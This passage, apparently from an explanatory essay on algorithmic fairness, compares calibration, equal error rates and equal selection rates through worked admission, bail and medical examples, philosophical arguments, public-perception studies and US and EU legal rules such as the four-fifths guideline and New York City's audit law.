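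A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates, because error rates also depend on people who are far from the threshold. Researchers call this the problem of inframarginality. Suppose 800 more people from group 2 apply to the training course, none of whom has any chance of completing it, and the office refuses them all. The false positive rate in group 2 falls from 5% to 2.5%, although the office has treated every original applicant as before. Similarly, police could lower a group's false positive rate in bail decisions by arresting more harmless people, whom the court would then release.

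Predictive values have the same weakness. If 200 people certain to complete the course applied from group 1, its PPV would rise from 80% to 85% without any change in the threshold. An auditor checking for a double standard would have to compare the least promising person the office admits from each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates often reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

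Equalizing error rates usually requires a separate threshold for each group, as in the Broward County comparison, so a court would treat people with the same risk differently. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, accepts that this is sometimes right. For instance, if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, a higher threshold for them may be justified. But the justification is then the greater harm, which need not be related to base rates or error rates.

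Long also uses thresholds to explain why calibration matters. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and a court unaware of the difference detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A white defendant with a score of 8 has a 20% chance of being detained needlessly, while a Black defendant with the same score has a 40% chance. The court has in effect set a lower risk threshold for Black defendants.

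### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Against equal false positive rates, Long asks whether people in the group with the higher rate have any reason to wish they were in the other one. If they do not, he argues, they have no complaint about the difference, and if nobody has a complaint, the difference is not unfair. His example is a teacher who marks the essays of two classes. Every essay deserves either an A or a B, and 20% of the Bs that the teacher gives are mistakes:

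| | Essays that deserve an A | Of those, given a B | Essays given a B | Of those, deserve an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Class 2 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |

Filbert, in class 2, wrote an A essay and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong mark as those in class 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he were in class 1, because the same teacher would have marked his essay the same way there.

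The numbers in the teacher example do not quite match the story. The teacher gives 20 As in class 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 10 As in class 2, of which 4 are mistakes. An A is therefore right 90% of the time in class 1 and 60% of the time in class 2, so the marks do not satisfy sufficiency.

The training-course example avoids this problem. Consider an applicant from group 2 who would complete the course but has a low score. Among people who would complete the course, the office turns away 20% in group 2 and 4% in group 1. If she belonged to group 1 and had the same file, she would have the same low score and the office would still refuse her. So far, Long is right that she has no reason to prefer group 1.

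But suppose she knows only that she would complete the course, and has not yet seen her file. Then she would rather be in group 1, because people there who would complete the course are more likely to have a file that shows it. Long's first premise holds if we imagine changing her group while keeping her file the same, but fails if we keep only her outcome the same. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare people with the same evidence, as defenders of calibration do, or people with the same outcome, as defenders of equal error rates do.

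Long compares people with the same evidence because the decision-maker cannot see the outcome. He describes a caving trip that is safe only for people under six feet tall. If the organizers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough but have only 120 places, they should hold a lottery in which everyone has the same 20% chance of missing out. The lottery gives men and women the same false positive rate. Long thinks equal error rates seem fair because we have such cases in mind. But when the organizers have to guess people's heights, they cannot give everyone who is short enough the same chance without applying different standards to men and women who seem equally likely to be too tall.

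He also argues that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a county gave money to defendants with a high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, so equalizing the rates would make it harder for them to get the money than for white defendants with the same risk.

Long overstates one point when he says that, with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. This is true in many realistic cases, including COMPAS, but it depends on how risk is distributed as well as on base rates. Suppose that in one group, 500 of 1,000 people are certain to be positive and the rest are certain not to be. In another group of 1,000, 500 people have a 60% chance of being positive and the rest have none. With a threshold of 50%,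 the false positive rate is zero in the first group, whose base rate is 50%, and 29% in the second, whose base rate is 30%.

### Belief, action and who pays for mistakes

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive values bear on what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on what to do. She thinks predictive parity is poorly suited to questions of fairness because they are usually about how we treat people.

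She gives two examples of the gap between belief and action. A doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who was in a house with a bat, even though the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should hold John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful criminal conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of civil liability.

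Hellman also doubts that a difference in accuracy is unfair in itself. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, we cannot tell whether it is unfair to men until we know whether its errors raise or lower men's marks.

She proposes looking at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which she calls error ratio parity. In her example, a medical test is about equally reliable for two groups, the Greens and the Blues, in the sense that its results have similar predictive values:

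| | Base rate | PPV | Negative predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 66% | 75% | 70% | 59% | 9% | 6.5 |
| Blues | 38% | 76% | 72% | 8% | 58% | 0.14 |

The test's errors are mostly false positives for Greens and mostly false negatives for Blues. If this were a test of dangerousness, it would look as though someone had decided that wrongly jailing a Green matters less than wrongly jailing a Blue. People would object if juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but not Black ones. Hellman suggests that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives may be a sign of a similar double standard.

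But Hellman concedes that the ratio may also be misleading, because of the inframarginality problem. In the training-course example, the office admits everyone with a high score and nobody else, yet the ratio is 6 in group 1 (24% to 4%) and 0.25 in group 2 (5% to 20%). Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not as unfairness in itself. She thinks people should respond by spending more on checking the data and asking whether even accurate data reflect an earlier injustice. For example, if people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and Black defendants more often left early because their schools were worse, a score that uses schooling may add to that injustice.

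Her distinction between belief and action does not by itself favour error rates, because defenders of a single threshold also say that action depends on how harmful mistakes would be. In their formula, those harms set the threshold and the calibrated score supplies the belief, so the court can decide what to do without knowing any group's error rates. The formula does not address why the evidence about some people is worse, or who should bear the consequences.

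Cole considered tests that predict poorly for minority applicants. With such a test, fewer of these applicants can show a high chance of success, so a rule based on predicted success selects fewer of them. She thought applicants should not suffer because an institution had failed to find a good test. Under her rule, the institution has to make up for poor prediction by selecting more minority applicants, and therefore has a reason to look for better tests. Hardt and colleagues made a similar argument for equalized odds in 2016.

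This is the best argument for equal error rates when the gap in error rates comes from poor information that the decision-maker could improve. It is weaker when the gap comes only from different base rates. It also depends on the decision-maker responding by improving the information. A lender could instead equalize error rates by judging everyone as poorly as it judges the group it knows least about.

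### A calibrated score that shuts out a group

An office can deliberately exclude a group while using a calibrated score and a single threshold. Suppose the training-course office wants to keep out group 2. It scores applicants on school marks and work history. In group 2, 400 applicants have good marks, including all 200 high scorers, and only work history distinguishes those likely to complete the course from the rest of the 400. The office stops using work history for group 2, perhaps on the pretext that it is hard to verify.

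Of the 400 applicants in group 2 with good marks, 170 would complete the course (160 of the high scorers and 10 of the others), so all 400 now get a score of 0.425. The other 600 get 0.05. These scores are calibrated, as are the unchanged scores in group 1. But if the office admits everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it admits 600 people from group 1 and nobody from group 2. The true positive rate is still 96% in group 1, but it has fallen from 80% to zero in group 2.

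In the abstract of a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel writes that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Long agrees that calibration is not enough for fairness. People can also complain that a procedure is less accurate than it needs to be, or that someone chose it to disadvantage them.

Error rates reveal the problem here, but the obvious remedy is for the office to start using group 2's work history again, not to equalize the rates. Using it would restore the 160 places for people who would complete the course and return the true positive rates to 96% and 80%, which are still unequal. Defenders of a single threshold can therefore accept the example if they add that decision-makers must use the best information available. They still have to say how much a decision-maker should spend on better information about a group when its predictions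 for that group are poor.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) think that such differences in accuracy can be a moral fault in the model itself. They argue that a model can be criticized simply for performing worse for a group that is already systematically disadvantaged, whatever decisions follow. This rejects Hellman's view that accuracy is mainly about belief, and it limits what Hedden's example can prove. His rooms are not disadvantaged groups, and nobody could reduce the mistakes in room B, because the outcome of a coin toss is uncertain even to someone who knows the coin's bias. A hospital or a lender often could reduce its mistakes by collecting better data. But it could also equalize accuracy by making its predictions worse for everyone else, so the complaint has to be that the disadvantaged group could have had better predictions.

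### Are social groups like rooms?

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions based on data about the person alone from predictions based on data about similar people. A coin's label describes that coin, but a defendant's risk score depends on how often other people with similar records reoffended. They argue that statistical criteria might be necessary for fairness in the second kind of prediction even if they are not in the first.

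They deny that the conclusion about coins carries over to people. Hedden's second version partly answers them, because it uses real people and an algorithm that may have learned from other people's data. If someone assigns those people to rooms at random, unequal error rates between the rooms still seem harmless. So fairness cannot require equal error rates for every possible way of dividing people up. That requirement would be hopeless to meet anyway, since a score can have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, but different ones for Black women.

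One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between all groups, but Hedden's rooms are not a counterexample to the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups, such as races, whose members have faced systematic disadvantage. A person's room has no effect on their coin, while race can affect someone's schooling, income, criminal record and chance of arrest. Hedden acknowledges these differences.

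Anyone who makes the narrower claim still has to explain what is wrong with unequal error rates in these groups. If the answer is that the data are biased or the features reflect past injustice, then the bias or injustice is the real wrong, and it could exist even where error rates are equal. If the answer is that mistakes do more harm to already disadvantaged people, Long's formula can give those mistakes more weight. Neither answer makes equal error rates a requirement in itself.

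Another reply is that Hedden asks whether a prediction is fair, whereas Hellman asks about the treatment that follows. Hedden argues that if using a fair prediction has bad effects, the fault may lie with the decision or with society, and that the problem is often best fixed there. He compares this to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes instead of exempting them from it.

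But Hedden accepts that such remedies are often politically impossible or outside the control of the algorithm's designer. In some of those cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm even though it is fair. In practice, his position is close to Hellman's. Both would investigate a large gap in error rates and could support changing how a court uses the score, though both deny that the gap is unfair in itself.

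### Rewriting the criteria

Benjamin Eva (2022) proposed another criterion, base-rate tracking, which requires that the difference between two groups' average scores match the difference between their base rates. Every score that is calibrated within groups meets this requirement, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. Hedden's predictor meets it too, since the average score is 0.5 in both rooms. Hedden did not include base-rate tracking among the eleven criteria he tested, so his example does not show that calibration is the only statistical criterion left.

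Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration. A score that is five points too high for everyone satisfies it, and so would the training-course score if the office randomly shuffled the scores within group 2. Testing for it can reveal that a score exaggerates the difference between two groups, but not that the score is useless for telling members of one group apart. Smola and Smola use the same condition in place of calibration, and the conflict remains. When base rates differ, base-rate tracking and the two balance conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect.

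Fabian Beigang (2023) reformulated equalized odds and predictive parity so that both can hold at once. His versions compare members of the two groups who are otherwise alike in relevant ways, using matching, a method from causal research. In the training-course example, an auditor could match people by score, which would give 200 high scorers and 400 low scorers from each group. If the office admits every high scorer, the true positive rate is 89%, the false positive rate is 9.5% and the PPV is 80% in both matched samples.

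Beigang accepts the impossibility theorem but argues that the usual criteria do not correctly express the ideas behind them, because they compare whole groups that differ in more than group membership. In the matched samples the base rates are equal, so the theorem no longer prevents the criteria from holding together. But the auditor has to choose what to match on, so the dispute about error rates becomes a dispute about which differences to remove. Matching on school marks, for example, removes any difference that comes from marks, including one that exists because one group went to worse schools.

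*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) weakens calibration to a criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's useful properties. Unlike calibration, Spanning can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. This avoids the conflict for anyone who thinks Spanning captures what matters about calibration, but not for someone who wants a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance of the outcome in every group.

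### Does fairness require calibration?

Most of the arguments so far question equal error rates, but some philosophers also doubt that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Employers rarely know whether a good interview predicts success equally well for every group of applicants, and few people would call an interview unfair just because it did not. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a related argument and sets aside failures of calibration with causes other than unequal base rates.

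A medical test shows why that restriction matters. Suppose a test for a disease has the same error rates in every town as the 80/20 rule. As with admission under that rule, a positive result means an 80% chance of disease in a town where half the people have it, but only a 50% chance where a fifth do. The test is not unfair to either town. If unequal error rates are not unfair when they result only from different base rates, it is hard to see why unequal predictive values with the same cause would be.

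Defenders of calibration can reply that a test result is only evidence, which a doctor should combine with the base rate before deciding on treatment. The doctor's final estimate would then be calibrated in both towns. This reply is convincing when the doctor knows the patient's town and can use that information. But in that case only the final estimate has to be calibrated, not a score supplied by someone else, as long as whoever uses the score knows how to correct it.

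Long's argument about hidden thresholds has the same limit. If a score of 8 means different risks for different groups, a court that believes it means the same risk for everyone will apply a double standard. The court can adjust if it knows the true risks, and Long notes that openly changing the scores may not change the decisions. Hellman likewise thinks equal predictive accuracy matters most when people cannot tell, or are not allowed to consider, which group someone belongs to. Many courts and lenders are in that position, and an uncalibrated score would be a serious problem for them.

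*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) concludes that a lack of calibration is unfair only in some cases. It also warns against generalizing from examples in which calibration or equal error rates seem essential. That warning applies to both sides of this dispute. Hedden's rooms show that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, and the medical test shows that a fair test can have unequal predictive values. Neither example settles what a bail court owes to defendants whose race has affected both their records and their chance of arrest.

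## The case for equal selection rates and for choosing by context

Unlike calibration and equal error rates, independence does not compare decisions with outcomes. Its defenders therefore have to explain why a decision-maker should select two groups at the same rate even when the outcome is more common in one of them.

### Reasons for equal selection rates

People in both groups may have an equal claim to the good being distributed. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, imagine an algorithm that sends rescue drones after a flood. An "orange" group lives mostly in the crowded city and a "green" group mostly in the suburbs. A drone saves more people in the city, so a rule that maximizes lives saved might make an orange person ten times as likely to survive as a green person. They argue that nobody deserves a worse chance of rescue for living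 in a suburb, but they accept that a good rule would compromise, because full equality would save fewer people. Their argument supports equal chances of rescue more directly than equal selection rates. If drones in the suburbs often fail, sending them to both groups at the same rate would still save a smaller share of green people.

Another argument for independence starts from past injustice. People differ in ability and ambition, but *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, suggests that these differences may cancel out across large groups. If they do, a lasting gap between groups is a sign that one had worse opportunities, and a decision that reproduces the gap continues the harm. Grazioso and colleagues call independence "non-conservative" because enforcing it often changes the status quo. The argument matters most for characteristics such as race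 and sex, which have limited people's chances in many areas of life at once.

Some people also value representation in itself. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict* describes a proposal by Davis and colleagues for "algorithmic reparation", under which a technology company's hiring tool would give higher scores to women, trans and non-binary applicants. The higher scores would partly make up for past exclusion, and Davis and colleagues also think these applicants would contribute something the company lacks.

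Equal selection rates do not guarantee representation, however. If 1,000 people from one group apply for a job and 100 from another, hiring 10% of each means 100 hires from the first and 10 from the second. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that if a random half of a group stops applying, a decision rule that met any of the three criteria still meets it. A bank could discourage people in one group from applying and still pass any of the three tests it passed before.

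### Two assumptions about measurement

Whether a recorded gap should be corrected depends on how it arose. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the traits a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the data used as proxies for them (the observed space). *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of bail decisions, where the construct could be whether a defendant commits a crime and the observation could be whether police rearrest the defendant.

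Nobody can see the construct directly, so decision-makers have to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get"**: the data reflect the real traits accurately, so recorded differences between groups are real.
- **"We're all equal"**: the groups are essentially the same in the real traits, so recorded differences come from the way someone measured them.

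Under the first assumption, equal selection rates are unfair to individuals because people with the same real traits get different decisions. Under the second, they correct a distortion. Biased data alone do not justify equal selection rates. Suppose the college's records show completion rates of 50% and 20%, but the true rates are 50% and 35%. The records exaggerate the gap, but selecting equal shares would overcorrect because the groups still differ.

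Friedler and colleagues call these assumptions worldviews, but researchers can sometimes test them with evidence. They have used blood tests to check assumptions about medical costs, and victim surveys to check assumptions about arrests.

Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, people's potential at birth. Groups with equal potential may develop unequal abilities because of schooling, money or prejudice. They call this "life's bias". For example, two groups may be equally likely to produce good salespeople, but members of one have to take odd jobs while members of the other can afford unpaid internships. By the time they apply for work, their qualifications actually differ. "We're all equal" is then true of their potential but not their abilities, and a perfectly accurate test would still show a gap.

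People control neither the errors in their records nor the circumstances they grew up in. So if the errors justify equal selection rates, the circumstances seem to as well. But some differences in upbringing may not be unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories, even if this gives their children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. They therefore consider a narrower rule: use independence if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

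They then reject this rule too. Suppose discrimination forces green mothers to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop a painful and deadly disorder before birth. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. Green families get the treatment more often, which violates independence, although the groups had equal potential and the cause is unjust. Nobody has any reason to prefer equal treatment rates here, because they would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one migraines.

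The flood example counts against the other half of the rule, because equal chances of rescue seem right even if people chose freely where to live. So background injustice is neither enough to justify equal selection rates nor always necessary. The medical example is also limited, because it works on the basis that healthy people do not want the treatment and everyone who needs it can have it, whereas most job applicants want the job whether or not they would do it well.

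### Careless selection and its consequences

Independence allows a decision-maker to select carelessly from one group, an objection that *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) repeats from Hardt and colleagues. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) also warns that a decision-maker could meet the criterion "in a perverse manner".

Careless selection can also damage a group's reputation. If the training-course office chose 400 people from group 1 by score and drew 400 from group 2 by lot, 320 of the first 400 would complete the course but only 80 of the second 400. Next year's staff might take this as proof that group 2 is unsuitable. Something similar happens when struggling firms appoint women as chief executives and then blame them for the results, a pattern the psychologists Michelle Ryan and Alexander Haslam named the "glass cliff".

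Defenders of independence can reply that it need not be the only requirement. The office could also be required to choose the most promising people in each group, as it does under the 40% rule. The other criteria have the same weakness, since an office can use a calibrated score to shut a group out. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reviews the arguments against independence and finds them "rather weak".

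Careful selection helps, but it does not remove the difference in results. The 40% rule admits 170 people from group 2 who would complete the course, which is more than twice as many as a lottery would admit but still far fewer than the number from group 1. To remove the difference, the office would also have to act after admission. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests summer classes, or introductory courses that assume less background knowledge. It adds that students from poorer backgrounds may get lower grades throughout university and then do equally well at work, so comparing results early could be misleading.

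The objection is therefore strongest against an institution that changes only its selection rates. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines when a fairness measure remains useful once people treat it as a target. Equal selection rates are good evidence of equal opportunity when they come from equal schooling, but not when an office produces them by adjusting its thresholds. Adjusting thresholds may still give some people opportunities they would otherwise have missed.

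### Detention, hiring and medicine

No criterion has won general agreement, and *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict* concludes that one may matter in some settings and not in others. The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* advises analysts to start from the goals of a policy and then look for a statistic that fits them. The relevant facts differ sharply between these three uses:

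| | Detention before trial | Hiring | Clinical risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of selection | Harms the person | Usually helps | Helps the sick, may harm the healthy |
| Scarcity | A court can release everyone | Few jobs at each firm, but many firms | Depends on the treatment |
| What the outcome reflects | Conduct, circumstances and policing | Effort, talent and opportunity | Illness, which nobody deserves |
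| Who uses the score | A judge | An employer or its software | A doctor with other evidence |

**Detention.** Equal detention rates have little appeal as a goal in themselves, because a court could reach them by jailing more harmless people from the group it now detains less. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that it matters which group bears needless detention, since this burdens defendants and often their families and neighbourhoods. By contrast, the harm to public safety from releasing people who reoffend depends mostly on the total number of such mistakes. This is a reason to watch false positive rates in particular. Bernard Harcourt objects to prediction itself, arguing that punishment should depend on what people have done rather than on what they are likely to do.

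The case for equal selection rates is stronger in hiring than in bail decisions. A job is a benefit, past opportunities affect who looks qualified, and employers can train people. Some randomness among similar candidates also does less harm in hiring, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, while a bail defendant has one hearing. An employer who thinks some qualifications are essential could instead equalize selection rates among applicants who have them, which is called conditional demographic parity, though people can still disagree about which qualifications should count.

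What people deserve may also differ from what an employer would gain by hiring them. Women who plan to have children may be more likely to take leave or resign. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that employers should still judge them by the skills they have worked to acquire. A score that accurately predicted length of service for both sexes would be calibrated but would still penalize these women.

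**Medicine.** When more people in one group are ill, treating both groups at the same rate would leave some of that group's patients without care. A doctor combines the score with an examination and the patient's wishes, so she needs to know what risk the score represents. This favours calibration, if the score predicts illness rather than cost. If treatment is scarce, the hospital must also decide whether to prioritise the sickest patients or those who would benefit most, and calibration does not determine which.

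Even within one use, selection can affect groups differently. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of targeted advertising, which may tell richer people about useful products and offer poorer people payday loans. Showing both groups the same number of advertisements would not treat them equally well.

An insurer that priced risk accurately would charge people with an expensive inherited disease more, but many people want insurers to ignore that cost because people aren't responsible for the diseases they inherit. The economist John Roemer describes such disagreements as about "when the competition starts". School leavers have had little control over their education, while applicants for a senior job have had years to show what they can do. The later the competition starts, the more a decision-maker should discount differences that arose before it.

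### Criteria and equal opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turn this idea into a formula. They define a person's advantage as what the person gets from a decision minus what the person deserves. Equal opportunity then means that equally deserving people have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group. Different assumptions about desert produce different criteria:

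| Criterion | What a person deserves | What the person gets | Type of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Separation | The actual outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Sufficiency | The prediction | The actual outcome | Luck egalitarian |

In the Rawlsian type, named after the philosopher John Rawls, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Luck egalitarians also want to correct for the effect of background on how much effort people make. Roemer therefore compares people by their rank within their own group. Suppose Alice and Bob have five years of education each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice should have the same prospects as Bob under the Rawlsian view, but the same prospects as Ben under Roemer's, because she and Ben are each the most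 educated of their sex.

The row for sufficiency may look odd because it treats a prediction as what someone deserves. Heidari and colleagues compare it to drunk driving. The law punishes equally dangerous drivers alike, even though only some of them crash, because who crashes is mostly luck.

On this account, separation and sufficiency conflict because they rest on different views of what people are responsible for. Heidari and colleagues think at most one of these views is usually acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to demand both criteria. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who wants both criteria how both views could be acceptable in that setting. But people can disagree about responsibility in the same setting, as they do about bail.

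The link between sufficiency and luck egalitarianism is also weak. Heidari and colleagues treat everyone with the same yes-or-no prediction as having the same rank. But when the training-course office admits every high scorer, the applicant ranked 300th in group 1 gets a place and the applicant ranked 300th in group 2 does not. If people of equal rank had equal chances of a place, the office would admit the same share of each group. Roemer's idea therefore leads more naturally to independence. Texas applies the idea to schools by guaranteeing a place at a state university to everyone in the top 10% of their high school class.

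*Relative notions of fairness* matches the ideas differently. It loosely links Rawls's view to independence, and links equal error rates to the view that decision-makers should discount the effects of past injustice. People must decide what individuals deserve before they can use a theory of equal opportunity to choose a criterion.

### Judging a rule by its consequences

Instead of asking which rate to equalize, an office can estimate how much each rule helps or harms each group. Petersen and Novick recommended something like this for tests in 1976. Suppose completing the training course is worth 4 points to a student, and the office's refusal leaves an applicant at 0. Someone who starts but does not finish might gain 1 point from learning useful skills, or lose 1 point through fees and missed wages. The totals are:

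| Rule | Group 1, non-finishers gain | Group 2, non-finishers gain | Group 1, non-finishers lose | Group 2, non-finishers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every high scorer | 2,040 | 680 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 80/20 rule | 1,700 | 800 | 1,500 | 480 |
| 40% rule | 1,360 | 910 | 1,200 | 450 |
| 20% rule | 680 | 680 | 600 | 600 |

If people who don't finish the course lose by starting it, admitting every high scorer is best for group 1, and no rule does better for group 2. The 40% rule adds only 10 completers from group 2, along with 190 people who start and fail. If non-finishers gain from starting, admitting every high scorer still gives the highest total, but the 40% rule is best for group 2. For that group, the order of the first three rules reverses when an unfinished course changes from a loss to a gain.

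The 20% rule gives both groups equal benefits, but group 2 gets no more than it would if the office admitted every high scorer, and group 1 gets two thirds fewer points. Philosophers call this levelling down. Some egalitarians would avoid it by choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group, even if that leaves the groups unequal.

The office could also give group 2's points extra weight. If non-finishers gain and group 2's points count three times, the first three rules are almost level, at 4,080, 4,100 and 4,090. If they count four times, the 40% rule leads with 5,000. But at that weight, admitting a low scorer from group 2 adds more to the total than admitting a high scorer from group 1 (4.6 points against 3.4), so the total is highest when all 800 places go to group 2. Most supporters of the 40% rule would not want that, so they must think that the extra weight should shrink as group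 2 gains, or that group 1 has claims that a higher total cannot override.

Heidari and colleagues propose training models to maximize the average benefit of the worst-off group, subject to a limit on prediction error. They tried this on data about violent crime in 1,994 US communities, comparing mostly white areas with the rest. A model that kept errors similar for both kinds of area did much worse for the worst-off group than their model did. But Heidari and colleagues invented the benefits for the illustration, and only their own model aimed to maximize them. The experiment shows that equalizing errors can conflict with improving welfare, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

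People who agree on the benefits can still disagree about how to compare groups. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) consider two measures, a group's average gain over its worst option and its average shortfall from its best option. They prove that both can be equal across groups only if the average gap between the best and worst options is the same for each group.

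In the training-course example, if non-finishers gain, giving everyone a place would produce an average gain of 2.5 points per person in group 1 and 1.6 in group 2. Under the 40% rule, group 1 gains 1.36, which is 1.14 short of that average, and group 2 gains 0.91, which is 0.69 short. The rule therefore favours group 1 if we compare gains and group 2 if we compare shortfalls. Mashiat and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in records of homeless services, where the actual allocation favoured households with children by one of these measures and households without children by the other.

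This method can simply move the dispute to the choice of values, since someone who wants the 40% rule can pick numbers that produce it. Outsiders can also check a selection rate more easily than an estimate of benefit. But the method does separate questions that evidence can answer from those it cannot. The college could find out whether former students who did not finish earn more than similar people who never enrolled. Earnings data cannot settle how much extra weight group 2 should have, and Heidari and colleagues say that such judgements need stakeholders and experts in the field, not just computer scientists.

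### What the public thinks is fair

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause (2019) showed online participants the predictions of two algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. They chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the fairness criterion that best matched those answers. Independence was most often the best match in both scenarios, criminal risk and medical risk, even when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier to compare.

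In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 online workers to compare two models for bail decisions. Each model equalized one property across races and let another vary. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but in every trade-off, each side had a sizeable minority who strongly preferred it.

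The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. Srivastava and colleagues looked for the criterion that best fitted a series of choices, while Harrison and colleagues made people give up one property to get another. Participants may also have made different assumptions about why the groups differed or how much harm a mistake would do, as experts do. Harrison and colleagues did not offer equal predictive values as an option, so their results cannot show whether the public would side with ProPublica or Northpointe.

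## What law and public bodies require

Most legal systems make no explicit use of formal fairness measures (Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison, 2020, *Legally grounded fairness objectives*). But several rules call for an employer, lender or software company to compare particular rates between groups, and those rates show which fairness criterion each rule resembles.

| Rule | What it compares | Nearest criterion | Status in December 2026 |
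|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths guideline | Selection rates in hiring and promotion | Independence, with a tolerance | Federal agency has voted to rescind it |
| New York City's audit rule | Selection rates, or shares above the median score | Independence, with no pass mark | In force |
| "Effects test" in US lending rules | Effects of a lender's practices on each group | Starts from independence | Removed in July 2026 |
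| EU equality directives | Whether a neutral practice disadvantages a group | Usually starts from independence | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Possible bias in a system's data | None named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The four-fifths guideline and New York City's audits

In 1978, four US agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under section 4D, if a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people.

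If an employer used the training-course scores to hire every high scorer, it would select 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a ratio of 0.33. The 80/20 rule, which has equal error rates, selects 50% and 32%, a ratio of 0.64, which is also below 0.8. With these base rates, a rule with equal error rates reaches 0.8 only if its true positive rate is at most twice its false positive rate. For example, a rule that selects 80% of the people who would succeed and 40% of those who would not has selection rates of 60% and 48%, a ratio of exactly 0.8.

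Sufficiency is even harder to reconcile with the four-fifths test. If a decision satisfies sufficiency and is better than chance, the ratio of selection rates is (p₂ − FOR) / (p₁ − FOR), where p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.2 are the base rates and FOR is the false omission rate that both groups share. This ratio cannot exceed p₂ / p₁ = 0.4. The four-fifths test allows some difference in selection rates but requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so no decision that is better than chance can satisfy both in this example.

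New York City uses the same ratio in Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish a summary. If the tool makes yes-or-no selections, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median in place of the selection rate. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but may leave out a category with less than 2% of the people in the data.

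An impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss a gap at the score the employer uses. In the earlier entrance test with four possible marks, half of each group scored above the overall median of 50, so the impact ratio would be 1, but with a pass mark of 70 it would be 0.56.

The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. It also does not require the audit to record who turned out to be good at the job, so the auditor may be unable to check separation or sufficiency. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that audits, including New York's, can certify a policy that was unequal from the start if they begin after an institution has chosen what to predict. Its example is the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

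### A gap opens an inquiry

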